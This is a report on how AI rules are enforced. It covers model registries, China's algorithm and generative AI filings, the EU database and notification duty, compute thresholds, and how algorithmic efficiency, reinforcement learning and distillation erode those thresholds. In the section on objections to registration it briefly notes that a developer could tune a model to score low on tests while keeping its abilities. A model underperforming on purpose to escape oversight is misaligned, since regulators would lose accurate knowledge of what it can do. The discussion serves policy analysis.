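# Can AI Rules Be Enforced? Registries, Action Restrictions, Compute Controls and Licensing Agencies

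## What does it take to enforce a rule about AI?

AI regulation consists of the laws and official requirements that govern how people and companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Most of it is recent. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and many other governments have since written laws, guidance or strategies that vary widely in legal force. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) reviewed the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no leading AI developer. They found that only 22 percent of the provisions on general-purpose AI were in binding law, and that none of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

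A binding rule changes little unless someone can find out who is breaking it and act against them. Governments have four main tools for this. A registry is an official list on which developers must record their AI systems, or owners must record their chips and computing clusters. An action restriction forbids an AI system or its users from doing a particular thing, such as producing sexual images of children. Compute controls limit who can obtain or use the chips that supply computing power, or "compute". A license is permission that a developer must get before training, releasing or exporting a model, and that the state can later withdraw. All four have precedents outside AI. For example, American companies register the securities they sell, and nobody may run a nuclear reactor in the United States without a license.

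### Models, chips and clouds

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights or parameters. During training, a computer processes enormous quantities of text, images or other data and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model predicts the data well. Later rounds of training shape how the model answers and acts. The resulting file can fit on a portable drive, since a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes. Anyone with a copy can pass it on and, with enough computing power, run the model or alter it with further training (fine-tuning). Some developers publish the file for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight", and they cannot recall the copies.

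Training the largest models takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized processors, called AI chips, working together. Regulators measure this work in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick, performs just under 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40 percent of that in a real training run. So 30,000 H100s running for 100 days (8.64×10⁶ seconds) perform about 30,000 × 4×10¹⁴ × 8.64×10⁶, or roughly 10²⁶, operations. Schwab and colleagues note that California's 2025 law on frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time) sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

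Very few companies can make such chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and a single company, ASML, builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to make them. The finished chips go into data centers, which are large buildings with heavy power supplies and conspicuous cooling equipment. Many developers rent chips over the internet from cloud companies, so the developer, the owner of the chips and the data center may be in three different countries.

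Rules on AI hardware are much easier to enforce than rules on model weights. Officials can count, trace and seize chips, but anyone who has the weights can send them across a border in the time it takes to copy the file.

### The steps of enforcement

To enforce a rule about AI, the state has to learn that a system exists, decide whether the rule covers it, detect a breach, identify who is responsible, and stop or punish them. Failure at any of these steps can make the rule unenforceable.

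Learning that a system exists is hard, because outsiders can see little of a model in training beyond the building that houses it. *AI Model Registries* (2024) presents registration as the remedy, since it lets governments know about the leading models and identify the ones a rule covers.

Deciding which models a rule covers is hard because a model's capabilities can change after release. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, point out that fine-tuning, better prompting and links to other software can all increase them. A regulator may rule a model out of scope and later discover that an added tool has made it capable enough to be covered.

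How officials detect a breach depends on what the rule forbids. An evaluator can test what a model is able to do before anyone uses it, but officials can detect a forbidden use only after it happens, and often they miss it even then. Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions target what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, and concluded that enforcement in those places doesn't begin until harm has occurred.

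*Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) describes how hard it is to police English sea fishing. Boats move around, landing sites are spread along the coast, and inspectors reach only a tiny share of vessels. The quota system therefore relied on fishermen to report their own catches, and they under-reported extensively. Because nobody could determine how many breaches went undetected, the ministry could not judge whether its methods worked or needed changing. Baldwin and Black consider making that judgment, and changing methods accordingly, part of enforcement. A low number of recorded AI violations would likewise leave it unclear whether the rules were working or breaches were going undetected.

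Enforcing a rule also requires deciding who is responsible for a violation, which could be the developer, the cloud company, the business that built a product on the model, or the user. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how to assign responsibility between a cloud provider and the customer renting its chips as an unsolved problem. It suggests reporting duties as a partial answer, because the provider can reasonably be expected to notice a violation before an international inspector does. New York City's law on hiring algorithms requires employers to have the tools audited, even when they bought them from someone else. Critics say the vendor is better placed to prevent discrimination.

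Stopping or punishing a rule-breaker requires legal powers, preferably graded ones. In Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's influential "enforcement pyramid", which Baldwin and Black summarize, the regulator starts with persuasion and escalates through warnings, civil penalties and criminal penalties to suspending and finally revoking a license. Gradual escalation suits a polluting factory better than a potential catastrophe, where the regulator may need to start near the top of the pyramid. Many AI bodies have none of these powers. Almost every evaluation body in Schwab and colleagues' sample lacks the power to act on what it finds.

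The four instruments strengthen different steps:

| Instrument | Where it helps most | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | Learning that a system exists; linking it to a responsible developer | Finding those who never register |
| Action restriction | Defining what counts as a breach | Detecting the breach and tracing the culprit |
| Compute control | Learning of large projects; stopping them by withholding chips | Governing what people do with a finished model |
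| License | Checking a model before release; withdrawing permission afterwards | Finding those who never apply |

### One model from training to release

Suppose a company called Alder plans to train a model called Heron. It rents 30,000 H100s from a cloud provider for 100 days, enough for the 10²⁶-operation training run calculated above.

Compute controls apply first. Export controls require government permission to send specified goods abroad, so if the provider wants to install the chips in a country they cover, it must get permission before Alder can rent them. A know-your-customer rule would require the provider to establish who Alder is. Some proposals would also build limits on use into the chips. The site is also big enough for satellites to find, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's figures. If the law requires a license for development, Alder needs it at this stage too. Supporters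 of licensing this early worry that somebody could steal Heron before its release, or that Alder might use it privately and never release it.

Alder then enters Heron in the registry, with its size, its training compute and a description of its data. The entry prevents nothing by itself, but it may help an official connect problems in different products. For example, if a hospital and a bank report similar malfunctions a year later in two products with different names, the official can see that both run on Heron.

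Before releasing Heron, Alder tests whether it gives dangerous help with, say, biological weapons, and sends the results to the licensing agency. The agency grants permission, refuses it or attaches conditions. A month later Alder updates the model, and the agency has to decide whether the new version still counts as the model it licensed.

Action restrictions apply mostly after a model is released. If a customer uses Heron to imitate a voice and defraud a pensioner, the police have to learn of the fraud, trace the customer and work out whether Alder, or the business whose app the customer used, shares the blame. If Alder had published the weights, the agency could revoke the license and fine the company, but every downloaded copy would still run.

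### Acting before harm or after it

Licenses and chip limits apply before harm occurs. Under liability rules, victims sue after they are harmed, and a court makes the responsible party pay. Fines also come after an offense, but a regulator can fine a company for failing to register a model even if the model never hurt anyone.

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation: whether authorities or private parties know more about the risk, whether those who cause harm could pay for all of it, whether their victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

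Liability works poorly when the possible harm is far larger than the responsible company could pay for. If a company worth $1 billion has a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $50 billion of damage, the expected damage is $500 million. But the company can lose at most the $1 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is $10 million, and on financial grounds alone it would refuse to spend $11 million to remove the whole risk. If victims can trace the damage to the model only half the time, the company's expected loss falls to $5 million.

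One argument for liability over regulation is that a developer usually understands its model better than an agency does, so the agency may demand the wrong precautions. Liability can also be cheaper to enforce. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, observes that officials ordinarily check compliance with regulation whether or not harm occurs, whereas a negligence court examines a company's care only after an accident. If a hundred companies are each inspected once a year and have one accident among them, regulation requires a hundred inspections and negligence requires one trial. In an earlier model from Shavell (1984), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, regulators lack knowledge and defendants may escape suit or be unable to pay, and using regulation and liability together generally works better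 than using either alone. Combining them seems the right starting point for AI, where both problems are severe.

### Whether a rule can work, and whether it would help

Guha and colleagues, a group centered on Stanford's law school and computer science department, offer a more direct test for AI rules.

They first ask whether a rule is technically feasible, meaning that experts agree on a method for doing what it requires. Their example is a duty to explain every prediction an AI system makes. Existing methods struggled with the most advanced systems, researchers disagreed about which methods to use, and the requirement could make the predictions less accurate.

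Institutional feasibility concerns the government's own capacity. Fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs in 2022 went into public service. Guha and colleagues also describe the federal database where sponsors of American clinical trials must record their results. A study of a sample of trials found almost 55 percent in violation, and officials had avoided punishing anyone even though penalties could run to thousands of dollars a day. The clear duty and real penalties did little good without an agency willing to act. Divided authority strains capacity further. Under the EU's AI Act, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains, national authorities generally police high-risk systems while the European Commission's AI Office polices general-purpose models, and the AI Office must still coordinate with national authorities to take coercive measures on their territory. *An Evaluation Framework for National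 AI Regulation* (2026), a scheme for scoring national policies, therefore checks for a dedicated body with statutory independence, investigative powers and formal links to other agencies.

A feasible rule can still fail to solve the problem it was written for, which Guha and colleagues call regulatory mismatch. In their example, restricting large open-weight models to prevent biological attacks leaves smaller and proprietary models available. An attacker would also need materials and a laboratory, so tighter control of laboratories might do more good. The goals of a single rule can also conflict. To check a system for racial bias, an auditor needs data on race, which privacy rules discourage collecting. In the US, 21 of 25 federal agencies cited data problems of this sort as an obstacle to assessing whether their programs treated groups fairly.

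Guha and colleagues use the framework to argue against rushing into heavy regulation, but that conclusion is open to dispute because some of their evidence is dated and agencies can build expertise over time. They showed that Wikipedia offered pointers on pandemic pathogens much like those that chatbots gave in 2023, but by 2026 Schwab and colleagues listed meaningful help toward biological weapons among the risks of newer models. This strengthens the case for restricting models, although the question about laboratories still applies. A legislature that waits for an agency to become skilled before giving it any work may also wait indefinitely, since agencies can learn by regulating. The US Food and Drug Administration approved its first AI-enabled medical device in 1995 and, by Guha and colleagues' own account, gained relevant expertise by regulating such products.

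### Evasion, capture and technical limits

AI rules fail in three main ways, and a shortage of staff, money or legal power makes each of them more likely.

Evasion means that people or companies escape a rule aimed at them, for example by smuggling chips or leaving a model off a registry. Some evasion is lawful. When the United States barred exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia designed slower ones that fell below the threshold. Such a redesign doesn't defeat the rule if the rule was meant to reduce risk and the slower chips carry less of it.

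Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator, bribed or not, favors the interests of those it regulates. Guha and colleagues think licensing, which some AI companies have requested, risks capture because a standard that only a handful of firms can meet shuts out their competitors. In Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a short summary of the same research, the group also warned about legislators who depend on industry experts to understand the risks.

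A rule runs into a technical limit when nobody, however honest or well funded, has a method that does what the rule needs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) reports critics' arguments that compliance with the EU's AI Act may be difficult or impossible to measure, because researchers have no agreed benchmarks for bias or interpretability. Some critics also argue that nobody can demonstrate that a large language model meets a given specification. Regulators can often manage without such a demonstration, using tests that lower the risk without proving its absence.

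Other limits on enforcement depend on the amount of compute involved. Koopmanschap and Barten define an "enforcement breaking point" as the amount of compute at which a policy stops working. Satellites reliably find data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. If developers learn to reach the same capability with less compute, the data centers that regulators need to find will eventually be too small for satellites to detect reliably, even if no one tries to hide them.

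## Can a registry tell the state which AI systems exist?

Regulators in most industries start with a list of what they regulate. American states record every car under its own number, the Environmental Protection Agency registers pesticides, and the Food and Drug Administration registers medical devices and the firms that make or import them. The United States has no such list for AI models. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that it should build one as a foundation for any later rules.

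Registration makes people and things "legible" to the state, a term Hadfield takes from the political scientist James Scott. Early states mapped plots of land and imposed surnames so that officials could work out who owed which taxes. AI used to be fairly legible because a bank's credit model or a hospital's tumor detector sat inside an organization that some regulator already knew. A general-purpose model can end up in many different products, and most of what anyone knows about it stays inside the company that built it. Safety researchers can test a car by buying one and crashing it, but an outsider who tests a chatbot by sending it questions cannot see which filters surround the model, and may not notice if the company changes it the following week.

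In July 2023 Hadfield, the legal scholar Tino Cuéllar and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry of large models. Before deploying such a model in the country, a developer would have to disclose the model's size, the compute and data used to train it, the source of the data, the tests the developer had run, and what the developer knew about the model's abilities and risks. The developer wouldn't have to meet any standard. Entries would be confidential, much like tax returns, with penalties for fraud or omissions. The three didn't claim that danger began at a particular size, and put the threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available, because the government lacked knowledge of models beyond that point.

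The proposal relies on buyers for much of its enforcement. A company that bought access to an unregistered model would face penalties, just as American employers can be penalized for hiring someone without checking that the person may legally work. A foreign developer would then need to register to find American customers. Officials could also suspend a registration, and customers would have to stop using the model, perhaps almost at once if their software checked the model's registration with every request. The scheme is weaker against a business that downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, and Hadfield leaves open whether the check should apply there. It also can't be enforced through buyers when a model has no customers.

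Hadfield would also register AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as ordering stock or signing contracts with little supervision. This registry would mainly serve the courts. Someone cheated by an agent needs the name and address of a person or company to sue, and without a registry may have no way to find out who started the agent.

### China's filing system

In March 2022, China's internet regulator began requiring companies to register recommendation algorithms, which choose the posts or videos people see. The duty covered services with "public opinion properties" or a capacity for "social mobilization", which loosely means anything that might sway or organize the public. Companies had to file within ten working days of launch. A 2023 rule extended the duty to services that generate text, voices or images. It also covered the firms that supply the technology behind those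 services, as 解, 任 and 周 explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a lawyers' guide to Chinese AI regulation.

The public part of these early filings contained very little. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, describe the entry for the "hot search" list on the social network Weibo. An outsider could more or less have guessed the formula, which adds up how much people search for, discuss and spread a topic, then multiplies the total by an interaction rate. The regulator receives more than the public does, according to the registry's user manual, including the name and source of each training dataset and a security self-assessment, but apparently not the code. Officials might have struggled to use the code anyway, since employees of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms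 to officials.

The written rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require much the same, but the procedure became far more demanding. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise based on 2024 interviews with lawyers who handle filings, describes the procedure in practice. Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer from the earlier example, wants to offer its model Heron in China. It needs no filing if only its own employees will use the model, or if it is using the model for research that never reaches the public. For a public chatbot, Alder would typically make the ordinary algorithm filing and then a second, much more detailed one.

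Sabio's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from a firm that sells help with the process, lists what the second filing covers. Alder would describe Heron's architecture, training methods and computing resources, and document the sources and scale of its data with licenses and contracts. It would also submit results from safety tests for harmful output, privacy breaches, false statements and vulnerability to manipulation, and from a check that the model doesn't refuse too many legitimate questions. Bit Wise adds that the attachments include the company's list of blocked keywords and its test questions.

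Alder's Chinese entity applies through the regulator's office in its province and supplies test accounts. Officials or their contractors test the model with questions before launch. If they dislike its answers, Alder adjusts the model and tries again. Once the national regulator accepts the filing, Alder must show the model's name and filing number in the product.

A company that builds an app directly on Heron has less to do. It registers with the local office, which records who runs the app and which model it uses. Writing prompts for Heron or connecting it to the company's documents usually doesn't change this requirement. Retraining Heron may change it, because the company would then control a model that nobody has filed. A company whose app runs on an unfiled foreign model generally can't use this simpler process.

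Scholars disagree about whether this counts as registration. Angela Huyue Zhang has described many companies as merely registering their security assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan, who co-wrote the 2022 study, thinks regulators made the process closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. The interviews support Sheehan's reading for public chatbots, which officials test before launch and can keep offline. The process for apps built on a filed model looks more like a true registry, though approval isn't automatic there either.

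The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed called the procedure poorly formalized and constantly changing. They disagreed about basic points, such as whether the company or the regulator starts the fuller filing, and whether provincial offices test models themselves or only pass documents to Beijing. One said, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." *企业AI备案了吗？* (朱 and 吕, 2026), a law firm's guide for companies, notes that there is still no public rule that sets a measurable threshold for when fine-tuning turns a registered app into a model that needs its own filing. It advises looking at whether the weights changed, whether the model can do materially different things, and who controls it. Sabio also found no single public checklist that covers every province.

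The regulator has tried to make filing easier. Officials in Beijing say they have cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). On November 9, 2026, a single website for generative AI, algorithm, synthetic-media and blockchain filings replaced the separate systems, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026).

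Both lists are growing quickly:

| Date | Generative AI services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| April 30, 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| June 30, 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The figures for the end of 2025 come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and subtracting that year's additions gives the line above. The April and June counts come from 朱 and 吕 and from Sabio. The latest counts come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). In September and October, local offices registered 224 applications, more than half as many as they had registered by the end of 2025.

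It is harder to tell how complete the lists are, because the regulator publishes only successful filings. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in the country, of which about 45 percent had completed the filing process. Some of the others may not have had to file, because academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to offer them to the public.

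A campaign against AI abuses that began in April 2026 gives a rougher clue. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) reports that officials took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products in the first phase. The campaign targeted products that had not been filed or registered, but also weak content filters, poisoned data and missing labels, and the regulator did not break down the total. If a tenth of the products had skipped filing or registration, that would be more than 1,400, nearly as many as the 1,586 entries on both lists at the end of June.

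Some of the gap comes from companies that misunderstand the rules. 朱 and 吕 describe a firm that put a filed model into its own product and assumed that the model developer's filing covered the product. Local inspectors disagreed. App store checks may be the best remedy so far. Huawei's store now checks for generative AI filings when it reviews apps. This is close to Hadfield's idea of making buyers check, except that a few large stores check on behalf of millions of users. These checks don't cover services that people reach through a website.

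### Europe's database and its notification duty

Guha and colleagues divide registration proposals into those that cover the most advanced models and those that cover AI in sensitive fields. The EU's AI Act covers both.

The Act sets up a database of "high-risk" systems in sensitive fields, such as those for sorting job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. Providers must register themselves and each system before putting it on the market. The entry describes the system's purpose, the information it uses and, briefly, how it operates. Most of the database is public, but systems for policing, migration and border control go into a closed section. Europe's lists therefore depend on a system's purpose, while China's depend mainly on whether the public can use it.

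If a provider concludes that its system falls in a listed field but poses no significant risk, the system is exempt from the high-risk rules, but the provider must still enter it in the database. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping this requirement, which would have left officials to find self-exempted systems on their own. The 2026 amendments kept the requirement but postponed the main high-risk rules for systems in the listed fields from August 2026 to December 2027, so compliance with the database rules has not yet been properly tested.

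The duty for large general-purpose models is simpler. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model's training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, or once the provider knows that it will. Heron's training run uses ten times that much compute, and Alder would know this when it booked the chips, so the Commission could learn of the model months before its release. The duty doesn't apply to a developer with no plans to sell in Europe.

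### Governments as registrants

The British and US governments have had trouble registering even their own AI systems, although the officials who must report them work for the government. The British government decided in February 2024 that its departments must publish records of the algorithmic tools they use. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records in January 2025. In the United States, a 2020 executive order told federal agencies to publish yearly inventories of their AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, checked 20 agencies' inventories in 2023 and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. Both lists have grown since then.

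Hardly anyone in these agencies had a commercial reason to hide AI systems. The order's definition of AI may have been part of the problem. Guha and colleagues cite research suggesting that its ambiguity led agencies to publish their inventories inconsistently. A private company with something to lose would have good reason to interpret an ambiguous definition in its own favor.

### Objections to registration

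Guha and colleagues worry first about the number of models. When they wrote, the model-sharing site Hugging Face alone hosted more than 120,000, and registering even a small share of them could overwhelm an agency. Staff would miss errors in individual entries and overlook the few models that mattered. This concern seems right for a registry that covers every model, and a lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the Chinese regulator was already struggling to keep up with filings. The concern is much weaker for a registry of only the very largest models, because few companies can afford to train them.

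But a short list needs a good rule for deciding which systems go on it. Capability would be the natural criterion, but researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a model could cause a catastrophe. Training compute is easier to measure, though smaller models keep catching up with larger ones. Registering by field of use requires separating AI from older software, and in places like hospitals the line between AI and ordinary decision-support tools is blurry. China's test of whether the public can use a service is comparatively easy to apply, but it reflects the state's concern with public opinion, so a powerful hacking tool that one company keeps for its own staff may not need an entry, while a public poem-writing app probably will.

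Hadfield answers that a registry doesn't have to track risk. If its purpose is to let the government find out what exists, including some harmless models is a tolerable mistake as long as registering them takes little work. That case for a broad registry doesn't extend to China's fuller filing, which involves data contracts and months of testing. But a simpler entry gives officials less to check.

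Developers may also avoid registering their systems or misdescribe them. If the duty to register depended on test scores, a developer could adjust a model to score low on the tests while keeping its abilities. Checking a suspicious entry might require an in-depth audit that the agency has neither the staff nor the legal power to carry out. The American clinical-trial database shows that violations can become widespread when nobody acts on bad filings.

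However, Guha and colleagues cite research finding that hedge funds misreported less after they had to register. AI developers might similarly keep better internal records if they had to file them, as Hadfield expects. Guha and colleagues also suggest that developers register their tests in advance, as is done in medicine, listing the datasets and measures they intend to use. This would make it harder to run many tests and report only the flattering ones. China's test accounts offer another check, though like the other measures they don't help with a company that never files. According to Sabio, a common cause of delay in China is that a safeguard described in the paperwork is missing from the product or doesn't work.

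Guha and colleagues also worry that a burdensome registry could slow down academics and open-source developers. Much of what outsiders know about large models comes from these groups, so the government could end up knowing less than before. Legislators can avoid most of this damage. The 2023 proposal set its threshold far above what a university could afford, and China exempts research that doesn't reach the public. But China's exemption also covers company laboratories, where the most capable models are kept for their first months.

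### Models that stay inside the laboratory

All of these schemes apply to products. China's filing rules cover services for the public, the 2023 American proposal covers models that a developer seeks to deploy, and the EU's notification duty covers models headed for the European market. A company that uses its best model only for its own research may not have to register it anywhere. This matters most if the company is researching AI, because the model could speed up the development of its successors while officials see only older products.

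Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, for example, gave internal data to METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speedup to AI's help with the research. Readers could not check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said publishing it could help other developers move faster.

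That is a serious reason not to publish the information, but a weak reason not to give it to a government in confidence. Hadfield's registry would keep entries secret for much the same reason tax offices keep commercial details secret. It would need good security, because a file describing how the leading laboratories speed up their research would be worth stealing. It would also need staff who could understand the material without ByteDance-style metaphors.

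Even so, the usual registry entry would have missed the acceleration METR found. It lists a model's size, training compute and data sources at one moment, but the acceleration came from how Anthropic was using its models in its own work. Officials would need regular reports on internal use and some way to check them. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so a registry that relied on the company's account would have understated it too.

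Governments have required some reporting on unreleased AI models. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers to tell the federal government when they were training a model above a set size, whether or not they had released anything. The Trump administration repealed the order in January 2025. California's 2025 law on frontier models requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Such rules cover models that a product registry would miss, but they still depend on developers to come forward and describe their work honestly.

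## Do compute thresholds pick out the right models?

The EU's notification duty and California's reporting duty both begin at a fixed amount of training compute. Legislators want to cover the models most likely to cause large-scale harm, and they need a test that developers can apply to themselves before they start building. Training compute suits this purpose because a developer can estimate it in advance with a short formula:

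C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change.

Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer of Heron, also trains Egret, a smaller model with 400 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4×10¹¹) × (1.5×10¹³), or 3.6×10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below California's 10²⁶.

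Anyone who knows which chips Alder used, and for how long, can check the answer. At the speed assumed for Heron, 30,000 H100s would need about 35 days to train Egret. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) emphasizes that a cloud provider can do this calculation from its own records, without seeing the model or the data. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) warns that the check is weaker if a developer spreads the run over several providers. Regulators have not yet built their own check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on figures from developers.

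Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips in 2024 cost about $70 million for a 10²⁶ run and about $7 million for a 10²⁵ run, not counting staff or experiments. Egret would have cost about $25 million. Most universities and small startups therefore fall below a compute threshold and don't need a special exemption.

### What each threshold triggers

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it |
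|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission; test the model; assess and reduce "systemic" risks; report serious incidents; protect the model and its hardware from attack |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of their risk assessments for internal use |
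| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a safety framework, and report safety incidents within 72 hours |

None of the three laws requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model. The EU's rules on general-purpose models became enforceable on August 2, 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

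Crossing the EU threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk, so Alder may try to show that Egret poses none despite its size. The European Commission's *Article 51* also lets the Commission classify a smaller model as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. California's law gives officials no comparable power over a model below its threshold.

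The 10²⁶ figure comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, since repealed. Developers of models above that level had to tell the government their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and what their safety tests found. The order set a much lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

### How a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, through better model designs, training methods and data. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in the field, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance at predicting text had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a range of 5 to 14 months.

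Three years contain four and a half periods of eight months, and 2^4.5 is about 23. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2023 would take about 4.4×10²⁴ in late 2026, less than half the EU's threshold. The answer depends heavily on the halving time:

| Halving time | Fall in compute over three years | What a 10²⁶ capability needs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | about 6-fold | 1.7×10²⁵ FLOP |
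| 8 months | about 23-fold | 4.4×10²⁴ FLOP |
| 5 months | about 150-fold | 6.8×10²³ FLOP |

Even at the slowest rate, the model would fall well below California's threshold. Chips also get cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, so it would grow about 2.7-fold in three years. Together with the 23-fold gain in efficiency, this would cut the cost of a $70 million training run to a little over $1 million.

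The Epoch estimate predates the newest models, and recent progress may be faster. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that some of these models advanced the frontier and that some took far less than 10²⁶ FLOP. McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research. If the halving time fell to four months, the compute needed would drop about 500-fold in three years.

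This disclosure is direct evidence that 10²⁶ is now too high to catch every leading model. Anthropic has an interest in the rules, but the disclosure is hardly self-serving. Since June, the company has proposed that legislators lower the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵, which McCandlish thinks would cover more of Anthropic's models than of most competitors'.

The disclosure's word "most" also leaves room for the largest Claude models to exceed 10²⁶, though the figures include later stages of training as well as the first, according to the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Other companies may use more. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, associates leading models with about 10²⁷, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Developers usually keep these numbers secret, so outsiders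 can't say how many strong models fall on each side of the threshold.

Lowering the threshold as fast as algorithms improve may not be right either. Heim and Koessler treat that pace as the most that better algorithms could justify, since a given capability may become less dangerous as society adapts. For example, once defenders have used a hacking model to find and fix the flaws it can exploit, a second model of the same strength does less harm. A lower threshold would also cover more startups and academics, and give the agency more models to oversee.

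### Capability from outside the main training run

Most of the evidence linking compute to performance concerns pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Later stages can also improve performance a great deal. In one of them, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as math problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes successful behavior more likely. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 predicted unseen text about equally well after pretraining, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference.

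Lawmakers can count the compute used after pretraining. SB 53 includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning in its total, and a recital in the EU's Act does much the same. Heim and Koessler advised against this in 2024, partly because fine-tuning usually took only around 1 percent as much compute as pretraining. That advice is now outdated, because following it would leave out a stage that produces much of a model's ability. According to Lorica, Anthropic worries that a limit on pretraining alone would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Counting the later stages doesn't fully solve the problem, though, because reinforcement learning may add more capability per operation than pretraining.

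Extra compute spent when a model is used is harder to count. A model needs roughly two operations per parameter to produce a token, so a 1,000-token answer from Egret takes about 8×10¹⁴ FLOP. If Egret reasons for a million tokens first, the answer takes a thousand times as much compute and may be much better, but Egret's training total stays at 3.6×10²⁵ FLOP.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this threatens the whole approach, because a model below the threshold could perform like one above it. The gain has limits, since an older model may not make good use of 100,000 times the usual computation without substantial further research. If the threshold also counted computation at the time of use, the total would depend on what each customer did with the model, so Alder could not know before release whether Egret would cross it.

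Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. A model trained with 9×10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold, might then perform like one trained with 4.5×10²⁵ to 1.8×10²⁶ FLOP. They expected such improvements to help larger models as well, leaving the order of models much the same. Compute could then still be used to rank models, but the fixed threshold would be in the wrong place.

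A third route is distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Suppose Egret generates a trillion tokens of training text, using 8×10²³ FLOP. Alder then trains a 30-billion-parameter student on 15 trillion tokens, including Egret's, using another 2.7×10²⁴ FLOP. Even if regulators count the compute used to generate the text, the total is 3.5×10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the EU's threshold. Alder doesn't have to count Egret's much larger training run, even though the student benefits from it.

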